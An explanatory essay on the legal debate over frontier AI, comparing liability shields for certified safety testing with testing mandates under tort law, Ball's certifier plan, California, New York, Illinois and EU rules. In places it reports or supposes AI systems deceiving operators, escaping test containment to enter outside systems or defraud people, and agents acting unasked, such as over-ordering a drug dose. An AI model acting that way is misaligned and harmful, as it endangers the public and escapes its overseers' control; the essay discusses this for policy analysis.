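# Legal Protection in Exchange for Safety Testing, or a Legal Duty to Test: The Debate over Frontier AI

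## What the law demands of frontier AI developers now

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, then refine it. It can then write software, answer medical questions or carry out a long task on a computer by itself. Only a handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers and define them in bills by the computing power used in training, the cost of training or the company's revenue.

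A model this general can also help people do harm. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer or an outside group tries to find out how much. Testers mostly check whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer systems, and whether it might escape its operators' control, for instance by deceiving them. They may ask the model the questions an attacker would ask, or have it attack a practice network. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such abilities also spread fast as they become cheaper. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year.

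Lawmakers who want this testing done have two main tools. A testing mandate requires developers to test or audit their models. A conditional liability protection, or shield, limits lawsuits against developers that meet stated testing or disclosure conditions. A shield is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so the debate has to start with what developers already owe the people they harm.

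### Negligence, and an attack on a hospital

Apart from some recent state laws on testing and transparency, developers' legal duties come mostly from tort law, which lets victims sue for compensation when someone wrongfully harms them. In the United States, tort law is largely state law that judges have developed case by case, and it covers new technologies by default. Ketan Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

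A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Suppose a customer uses a frontier model to write malicious software that locks up a hospital's computers. Surgeons postpone an operation, and the patient suffers a permanent injury. The attacker is plainly liable but may be impossible to find, so the patient and the hospital sue the developer.

They must first show that the developer owed them a *duty* of care. Everyone owes one to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, so the patient doesn't need a contract with the developer. The duty is much narrower for purely financial loss and for emotional distress, so the injured patient is in a better position than the hospital, which would struggle to recover if it lost only a week of billing.

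*Breach* means that the developer fell short of reasonable care, and this is where testing matters most. The questions are whether the developer checked before release that the model could write such software, and whether it installed safeguards that worked. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts usually treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and the violation of a safety statute as stronger evidence still. Obeying the rules helps a defendant but does not by itself win the case.

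*Causation* is probably the hardest element for the patient to prove. As a factual matter, the patient must show that the attack would have failed without the model, or with reasonable safeguards on it. The claim fails if the attacker could have done the same with freely available tools. A victim may also never learn which model the attacker used, or that AI was involved at all. The criminal's choice to attack the hospital is also a legal obstacle. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is that such a choice breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and AI companies have warned about misuse so publicly that they would have trouble calling it unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers even against claims over foreseeable misuse, and states may differ on AI. OpenAI is already contesting the point in a Florida suit over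 the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

The last element is *harm*, an actual injury of a kind the law compensates. If the hospital had restored its systems from backups within minutes and nobody had suffered, there would be little or nothing to sue over, however reckless the release was.

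### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove breach, because the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger and must pay for any resulting injuries. Courts reserve this rule for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, which they judge by the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they typically do not apply the rule to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. Product liability, a separate body of law covering defective goods, is strict in some respects and closer to negligence in others. Whether AI software counts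 as a product is unsettled in most states.

The choice between the two rules affects more than who wins in court. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the reasoning in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident causes. The social goal is to minimize *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

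Suppose testing and safeguards cost $10 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion attack from 3% to 1%. Without them, the expected harm is $30 million. With them, the total expected cost is $20 million, made up of $10 million for precautions and $10 million in remaining expected harm, so the precautions are worth buying. A strictly liable developer bears the full total either way, so it would choose to test. A developer under a negligence rule would also test if courts count testing as part of reasonable care, because it would then pay $10 million for care instead of facing $30 million in expected damages.

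Under negligence, hospitals and patients bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm, so a careful developer has too little reason to limit how many models it releases, or how widely. It also has too little reason to take any precaution that courts cannot easily write into the standard of care. Shavell's example is research and development, and much of the safety work AI needs is research that nobody has done yet. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that negligence only pushes developers toward established practices. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because developers do not collect all the benefits of their models either. A model that can attack a hospital's network may also help its defenders find weaknesses, and a developer that had to pay for every misuse might withhold the model from both attackers and defenders.

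### The first chatbot suits

Courts have begun to hear cases, though the best known concern harm to a chatbot's own users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related suits, so no jury decided what care the company should have taken.

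Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence, which covers both possibilities on the open question of law. OpenAI disputes causation. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

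After a hearing on January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from several California counties, including the Raine case, and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed on October 14, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the group. Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits the same day, mainly accusing OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not. Their complaints also raise the danger of AI agents committing computer crimes against their users' wishes. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, so a company can evidently be sued over the testing it does as well as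 for failing to test.

Developers can already be held liable for AI harm, and they are paying lawyers and, in some cases, settlements as a result. But the law has not settled what reasonable care requires of them. Legislatures have clarified a few points. California, for example, has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### How strong a legal protection can be

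A shield's effect on the hospital case depends heavily on how a legislature writes it. *Immunity* ends the suit no matter how careless the developer was. An *affirmative defense* defeats the claim if the developer proves a particular fact, such as that it held a valid safety certificate. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the court assumes that the developer took due care unless the patient's evidence shows otherwise.

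All of these go further than the present rule, under which a developer's compliance with safety regulations is one piece of evidence among others. Any of them can be conditional or unconditional. Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, is the usual example of a broad, unconditional protection. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise against anything like it for frontier AI. They are more open to conditional shields, but warn that a company sure of its protection has less reason to do more than the conditions require. Under Ball's conditional proposal, developers who volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, such as a claim over the attack on the hospital.

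### Shavell's four factors

Economists of law have long asked whether society should control risks through lawsuits or safety rules. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gave the question its standard form. Rules and inspections work before harm occurs (*ex ante*), and damages work afterwards (*ex post*). Shavell argued that the better choice depends on four things: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Ordinary accidents mostly favor liability, while serious hazards to health and the environment tend to call for regulation. He thought societies had largely followed this division.

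Frontier AI is not a clear case for either liability or regulation, and people in the debate disagree largely because they weigh the factors differently. Weil argues for liability on the grounds that the companies training the models understand them far better than any agency does, and that nobody can yet write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable system safe. A developer that expects to pay for the damage will look for precautions a regulator would not think of.

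Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that regulators will know less than the companies, but if forced to choose, they would probably still take regulation over tort law because of the middle two factors. A developer cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this limit applies to big firms as well as individuals. Many victims will also never sue, because they cannot trace the harm to a model or because it is spread thinly over many people. Weil replies that harm from AI should be easier to trace than harm from carbon emissions, which seems right for the hospital but much less so for election interference. He concedes that lawsuits cannot address some harms. If one company publishes a model, rivals learn from it, and the added pressure leads another to release something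 unsafe, no court will hold the first company responsible.

Supporters of a shield share Weil's doubts about regulators. Ball expects traditional agencies to adapt too slowly, so he would have competing private bodies do the checking. But these supporters also object to the cost of litigation, and Shavell's figures give them some support. By several estimates, the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers most. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) sets out to rebut this view. Liability can also be cheaper than regulation, because lawsuits cost money only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. With so few frontier developers to inspect,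 however, that advantage is probably small.

A shield also directly affects one of Shavell's factors, because it deliberately raises the chance that an injurer escapes suit. It can make the public safer only if the resulting testing prevents more harm than the lost threat of damages would have. A mandate does not require this tradeoff, because a legislature can order testing and leave victims' claims as they are. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), describes regulators who make mistakes because they lack information and a threat of suit that is too weak because some injurers never pay in full. It concludes that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either alone. Few people in the AI debate want to abolish lawsuits or do without testing. They disagree about whether the law should encourage testing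 by offering developers protection from suits, require it, or leave it to the threat of suit.

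## How a trade of legal protection for certified testing works

Ball published his plan for conditional legal protection in April 2025. Under the plan, private certifiers licensed by a government commission would audit developers that volunteer.

Ball took much of the design from an older proposal, called a regulatory market, in which the audits were compulsory. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and a fuller one in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve it and apply for a license. Every developer must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose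 which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but aren't supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its license.

Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to see what harmful help the model will give. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods give "high confidence" that terrorists could not use the model to get better at producing dangerous toxins. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence, starting with a general principle and adding specific requirements or measurements over time.

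Ball kept the competing private regulators but made participation voluntary, with the shield as the reason for developers to join. Hadfield supports this as a way to get started. In *Private Governance*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she explained that the original idea was a mandate, but that a government can hardly order developers to hire approved regulators when so few exist. A shield could create the demand that leads more of them to form. She sees the trade as a step toward a regulatory market and not necessarily a permanent alternative to a mandate. Ball is open to a similar shift, and would be happy for lawmakers to write one approach to governance into law if it turned out to be the best.

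### The bargain step by step

A legislature would first set up the commission. Ball would prefer Congress to do this, so that one rule applies nationwide, but he wrote the plan so that a state could adopt it too. A federal commission would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with appointees of Congress and the president, ideally from outside government. The commission could approve certifiers, investigate them and revoke their licenses. Ball would not give it broad power to write rules, because he wants to limit political interference. When a certifier applies, the commission would mainly judge its technical ability to do the job.

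The certifiers publish their own standards for safety and security. Ball hopes the commission will license several certifiers, perhaps including specialists in startups or in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The certifiers would have to be independent of the industry, which will be difficult because some of the people who know how to test frontier models will come from the companies that build them and may own a stake in one. Ball suggests making staff sell those stakes, keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards, or capping the share of staff with an industry background.

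Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of certification, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote the plan. In the interview with Hadfield, Freedman said the government should also check that a certifier can afford to turn developers away. A certifier that needs to approve four out of five labs to stay in business, he argued, will find a way to approve them.

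A developer that wants the legal protection applies to the certifier of its choice, which checks it against the published standards and audits it once a year. Ball proposes that the certifier assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because developers now update their models almost weekly and a rule tied to particular models would soon be out of date. *Putting Private Governance into Action*, a shorter version of the plan in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that a developer can leave at any time and lose only the protection, which makes the offer "all upside" for developers.

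Because joining is voluntary, the plan covers only developers who think the legal protection is worth having. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Anton Leicht worries that a company that believes it is about to release something that will transform the world may not care much about lawsuits years away, so it might stay out just when testing matters most. Leicht also points out that the offer is attractive only while developers fear lawsuits. If a legislature made liability law more predictable, fewer developers would sign up, so lawmakers who like the plan have a reason not to fix bad liability law.

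In return for certification, the law blocks tort claims against the developer over other people's misuse of its models. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence means an extreme failure of care, so a developer that was merely careless keeps its protection. The plan doesn't affect claims under other laws, such as consumer protection or civil rights statutes, so state attorneys general could still sue a developer for misleading the public about safety.

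A developer can also lose its future protection. Its certifier can withdraw it if the developer stops meeting the standards. The commission, which periodically audits and relicenses certifiers, can revoke a certifier's license for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer that certifier approved then loses its protection, including those that followed the rules.

### Would revocation keep certifiers strict?

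Ball included this last rule because developers choose their own certifiers, and a certifier that depends on their business has a reason to be lenient. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped around for favorable ratings.

In Ball's example, two developers, Company A and Company B, both want the most lenient certifier on the market. Company B's model causes a major harm, the commission finds that the certifier supervised Company B badly, and the commission revokes the certifier's license. Company A then loses its legal protection too. If Company A foresees this, it should avoid the lenient certifier.

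How much a developer stands to lose depends on how long it goes without legal protection. In the Hyperdimensional version, Ball imagines a certifier that quietly lets one developer skip an expensive defense against a known attack. Criminals then steal the data of hundreds of millions of users, and the certifier loses its license. The developer at fault struggles to find a new certifier. A blameless developer that used the same certifier can sign up with another, so its punishment may be only a few months of exposure to lawsuits.

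That may be too little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lenient certifier saves Company A $20 million a year in testing and delays. The chance of revocation is 5% a year, Company A would need six months to get recertified, and without a shield it would face misuse claims worth $100 million a year. Its expected loss from choosing the lenient certifier is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $2.5 million a year, far less than the $20 million it saves. The chance of revocation would have to rise above 40% a year for a stricter certifier to be the better choice.

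A legislature could increase the penalty by applying it to past harms. In replies to readers on Hyperdimensional, Ball mentioned making a company retroactively liable for a harm so bad that the company lost its certification because of it. This would penalize only the developer at fault. If revocation instead reopened the previous three years of claims against every client, Company A's expected loss would rise to $17.5 million, close to what it saves. But then no developer could rely on its certificate, and that reliability is most of what the plan offers.

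It is also unclear whether a commission would dare to use its power of revocation. Ball himself told a reader that revocation is "a really expensive thing for a state to do" and that the harm would have to be quite bad before a state would do it. He thinks this gives certifiers a special reason to worry about major harms, but it probably also means that they could get away with ordinary leniency.

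Revoking a certifier's license is also more disruptive when the certifier covers more developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If four of them used the same lenient certifier, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under great pressure to find another solution. Developers might therefore be safer if they all chose the same lenient certifier, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

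Hadfield and Clark anticipated part of this problem. They argue that the threat of revocation is realistic only if the market can support several regulators and companies can switch between them fairly easily, and they suggest that governments might limit each regulator's market share. They concede that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were building a particular kind of AI, and five companies is not many more. In Ball's plan, easy switching would let the commission revoke a certifier's license without much harm to innocent companies, but it would also reduce the penalty for picking a bad certifier.

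The commission would also need to notice when a certifier had become too lenient. Hadfield and Clark want the government to measure whether private regulators achieve its goals. Ball leaves numerical targets for later, when lawmakers have more data on real harms. In the early years, the commission would therefore have to rely on its own judgment of each certifier's methods or wait for something to go wrong. Weil objects that a government with enough expertise to second-guess the certifiers would have much less need for them. Hadfield and Clark's answer is that a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. That is a good argument for AI in general but a weak one for frontier AI, where there could be as many certifiers as developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few labs, assessment by the government itself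 could be faster and more independent.

Hadfield argues that the credit-rating agencies don't show what would happen under her model, because the law had shielded them from liability for their ratings and the government did not oversee how well they did their job. Her model relies mainly on strong government oversight to prevent a race to the bottom. But she and Clark also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where a regulator existed but its oversight was badly underfunded. A commission without money or technical staff could fail in the same way.

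Smaller penalties would probably help more than the threat of a very large one. Hadfield and Clark would let governments suspend a license or attach conditions to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could also issue fines, modeled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. A commission would be much more willing to fine a certifier than to revoke its license and strip several major companies of legal protection. Revocation as Ball designed it might well deter outright collusion, since a certifier without a license has nothing to sell, but it would do much less to stop certifiers from competing for clients by being slightly easier to satisfy.

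### Stronger and weaker shields

Ball thinks a full shield would attract the most developers, but he also offers lawmakers some weaker versions. They could limit the full shield to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage or some number of deaths. Above that line, a developer would get either a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, lawmakers could replace the full shield with a rebuttable presumption that applies to every tort claim, whether or not anyone misused the model. This would cover more cases but protect the developer less in each. Ball expects some companies would then decline to take part.

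A damage threshold is hard to apply because someone would have to estimate the damages before a case could begin, and courts usually work them out at the end. Ball would have the law name a neutral third party to make the estimate. The threshold also makes one victim's rights depend on how much harm others suffered. If a cyberattack causes $490 million in damage, an injured patient cannot sue a careless developer, but if the same attack spreads to a few more hospitals, the patient can. Still, some limit of this kind seems sensible, and Freedman also wants to keep the very largest harms out of the program.

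Connecticut has enacted something weaker than any of Ball's options. Under a 2026 law, the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot program and may approve up to five certifiers. Companies can volunteer to have their AI models checked. Those that pass get "evidentiary support" if someone sues them, but not a shield from liability, according to Fathom, which welcomed the law. The pilot begins on July 1, 2027, according to the auditing company BABL AI, and a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate it and recommend whether to make it permanent. Since courts already treat compliance with industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, the certificate may not add much. The pilot should at least show whether developers will volunteer in exchange for such limited protection. California's SB 813, which failed, would have offered them stronger protection.

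### Three cases

Ball's plan has the clearest effect on *customer misuse*, such as the attack on the hospital. If the developer held a valid certificate when its customer used the model to write the malicious software, the injured patient could no longer win by showing that the developer had failed to run a test that a reasonable company would have run. The patient would have to show recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The version with a $500 million threshold gives the same result, because an attack on one hospital would fall far below it. If the developer had only a rebuttable presumption, the patient could continue with the suit but would need evidence of carelessness strong enough to outweigh the certificate, perhaps from the developer's own test records.

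If the legal protection holds and nobody can find the attacker, the patient may receive no compensation. Hadfield notes that Congress set up funds to compensate victims when it restricted lawsuits over vaccine injuries and the September 11 attacks. Ball's plan doesn't include such a fund.

A *malfunction in a customer's hands* is harder to classify. Suppose the hospital itself uses an AI agent to manage drug orders, and the agent orders ten times the correct dose although nobody asked it to. The patient's claim is about a faulty product, and no one has misused anything. Ball's paper limits the full shield to misuse, so the patient could apparently sue the developer as before. But his newsletter version offers protection from all tort liability in the state, which would block the claim. A presumption covering every tort claim would make the patient's claim harder to win.

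Even under the narrower wording, the developer would have an incentive to argue that the hospital had misused the model, for instance by letting it place orders without a pharmacist's approval. A court would then have to decide what counts as misuse. One reader asked Ball about a startup whose agent was supposed to give elderly people financial advice but scammed them out of millions. Ball replied on Hyperdimensional that the result would depend on the facts, most importantly whether the developer had deployed the agent itself or sold it to another company that did. He suspected that such a serious failure would point to some wrongdoing by the developer. His answer may be reasonable, but it leaves much for the courts to settle. A legislature that adopted the plan would need to define misuse carefully, especially as agents do more work without a person directing each step.

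The remaining case is *harm during the developer's own testing*, which Ball's shield does not cover because it excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models. His paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a secure environment during a test and starts defrauding people on the internet. He thinks few would dispute that OpenAI should be liable.

Between July and September 2026, several leading developers disclosed that models under test had entered outside companies' computer systems. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed in a September assessment, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Weil writes that a July breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment. He expects the worst AI disasters to involve the same failures.

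Under Ball's plan, a company whose systems a model entered this way could sue the developer for negligence, whether or not the developer held a certificate. The company would still have to prove a loss that the law compensates, which could be difficult if its only expense was an investigation. Leaving the developer liable makes sense because it decides how to run the test and whether the test computers can reach the internet.

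The plan is less clear about tests that someone else runs. If a certifier or another outside evaluator tests a model and the model escapes, a court might treat the test as the developer's own use of the model or as another party's use. In the second case, the court would also have to decide whether a badly run test is misuse. Because the trade is meant to increase testing, lawmakers should settle these questions before they offer the shield.

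### The RISE Act

A conditional shield does not require Ball's certifiers. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which would protect developers that publish information about their products. A developer would have to release a model card, which describes the model's training data, evaluations and limitations, among other things, and a model specification, which includes the instructions that shape its behavior. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures, and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new problem. In return, it would be immune from civil liability for the model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a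 doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client, unless the developer was reckless or engaged in willful misconduct. So the act would cover some malfunctions that Ball's paper leaves to the courts, such as a wrong dose that a doctor accepts from the model, but not the criminal attack on the hospital. Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denied that this was "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. The act does little to encourage better testing, because it sets no minimum for the tests themselves. A developer would have to describe how it evaluated its model, but no outside body would check whether the evaluation was adequate. Illinois's SB 3444 later attached a shield to published safety reports.

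## What a legal duty to test requires

A mandate's main advantage over a voluntary trade is that it covers developers who would refuse the trade. In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how frontier developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta declined, but the Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models still applies to Meta. The company Leicht worries about, which expects to transform the world and doesn't much fear a lawsuit, could not opt out of a mandate either. A careful developer would also have less reason to fear that a rival will get ahead by skipping the tests.

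Supporters also favor mandates because they require testing before anyone is hurt. The hospital patient can sue only after the attack, and money does not undo a permanent injury. The argument is even stronger for harms too large for any developer to pay for. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made the political case in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

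How much a mandate achieves depends on what it requires, and people use the word for four different duties. For example, a duty to publish and follow a *safety plan* would require the developer whose model helped lock up the hospital's computers to explain publicly how it checks whether its models can write malicious software, and then to run those checks. In a *compliance audit*, an outsider would examine the developer's records to see whether it had run them. In an *outside model test*, the outsider would get access to the model and try to make it write the software. Under a *release gate*, the developer could not release the model until it passed.

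The American laws enacted so far require a plan and, in Illinois, an audit. Three major proposals in Congress go further, but none is law as of early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Who checks | Against what standard | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | The developer, plus a yearly auditor | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Fine of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation |
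| EU AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | State-of-the-art test methods | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of the model |
| SB 53, California | The developer | Its own published plan | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | The developer | Its own published plan | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315, Illinois | A yearly auditor, from 2028 | The developer's own published plan | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
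| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Licensed private auditors, twice a year | "Acceptable levels" of risk mitigation | $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (revised, pending) | Private verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | Private verification organizations | Conditions for federal approval | No release without approval |
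| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards | Civil penalties; government can block release |

### California and New York settle for a published plan

The first major American bill went much further than the state laws that followed it. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before release, a developer would have had to test whether such a model could cause or enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the means to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.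 The developer would have run the tests and judged the risk itself, and the state attorney general could only have challenged that judgment in court.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This is a problem for any mandate with a fixed threshold. If Ball is right that a capability costs about a tenth as much after a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will have a $10 million equivalent next year, which the bill would not have covered. The threshold still does some good, because someone will have tested the dangerous ability when it first appeared, giving everyone else a year's warning. That warning is much more useful if the danger is a software flaw that people can fix in the meantime than if it is help with a biological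 weapon.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A well-funded startup with few customers could therefore train a frontier model and have far fewer duties. SB 53 also requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

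SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

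The attorney general can fine a developer for breaking its own plan, which turns the company's voluntary promises into legal duties. The threat of a fine also gives the company a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment to "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to break than a commitment to run a specific test of the model's hacking ability.

A developer can also keep every promise and still release a dangerous model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a version of the federal FRONTIER Act let developers decide whether to release seriously threatening models. The objection applies more strongly to SB 53. If a developer's plan allows it to release a model that helps attackers, the public may learn of the danger from the company's own report on the day the model comes out. Publication helps outside researchers and rival companies notice weak testing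 and gives the attorney general something to enforce, but it cannot stop a release.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act also contained an audit requirement, which was dropped after months of negotiations and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the release ban was dropped too. The final law is close to SB 53 and applies from January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which is a fair description of what legislatures could pass in 2025.

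### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, with support from some of the companies it covers. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its major addition is a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state requires this. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

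The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan. This audit is possible before anyone has agreed on how to measure a model's danger, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran a promised test without knowing whether the test was good. But this also means that if the hospital developer's plan called for a weak test and the developer ran it, the auditor would have to report that the developer complied.

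The developer also picks and pays the auditor, which creates the same incentive problem as in Ball's plan. The problem is milder here because an auditor has less room for leniency when checking whether a test took place. Legislators tried to limit it with amendments on auditors' qualifications and on what an audit must include, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Those amendments also set rules for protecting proprietary information, which partly answers the common complaint that auditors will expose trade secrets.

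The fines are small. The maximum of $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is negligible for the largest developers. By contrast, the European Commission could fine a developer with €20 billion in revenue up to €600 million. In the earlier hypothetical example, a lenient certifier saved a developer $20 million a year. A company facing that choice in Illinois would have to expect several violations to be discovered each year before the fines alone outweighed the savings. Embarrassment and the risk of private lawsuits probably matter more.

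### Testing the model itself

The EU AI Act comes closer to a real duty to test. It applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, and must try to make it misbehave. The Act lets the developer do this alone, but companies that sign the code of practice also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already known to be safe or they search and cannot find an evaluator. The Commission can also test a model itself. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines and demand that a developer restrict or recall a model.

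The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests that there are few of them. There is also little agreement on what makes a good evaluation. If a tester gets a model to break into a practice network, that shows the model can do it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a more skilled attacker with better tools might succeed. Defenders also need models with this ability, so a sensible standard couldn't simply require that a model lack it. The standard would also have to judge the safeguards around the model.

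The lack of mature standards is a weaker objection to requiring outside testing than to requiring models to pass a test before release, because regulators can learn from a test that has no passing score. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal partly took this view in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, whose stated purpose includes giving Congress the test data it needs to decide on further regulation. But the bill would also have kept a model off the market until it met federal safety criteria, and the government would have needed standards before it could enforce that rule. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy would have run the program.

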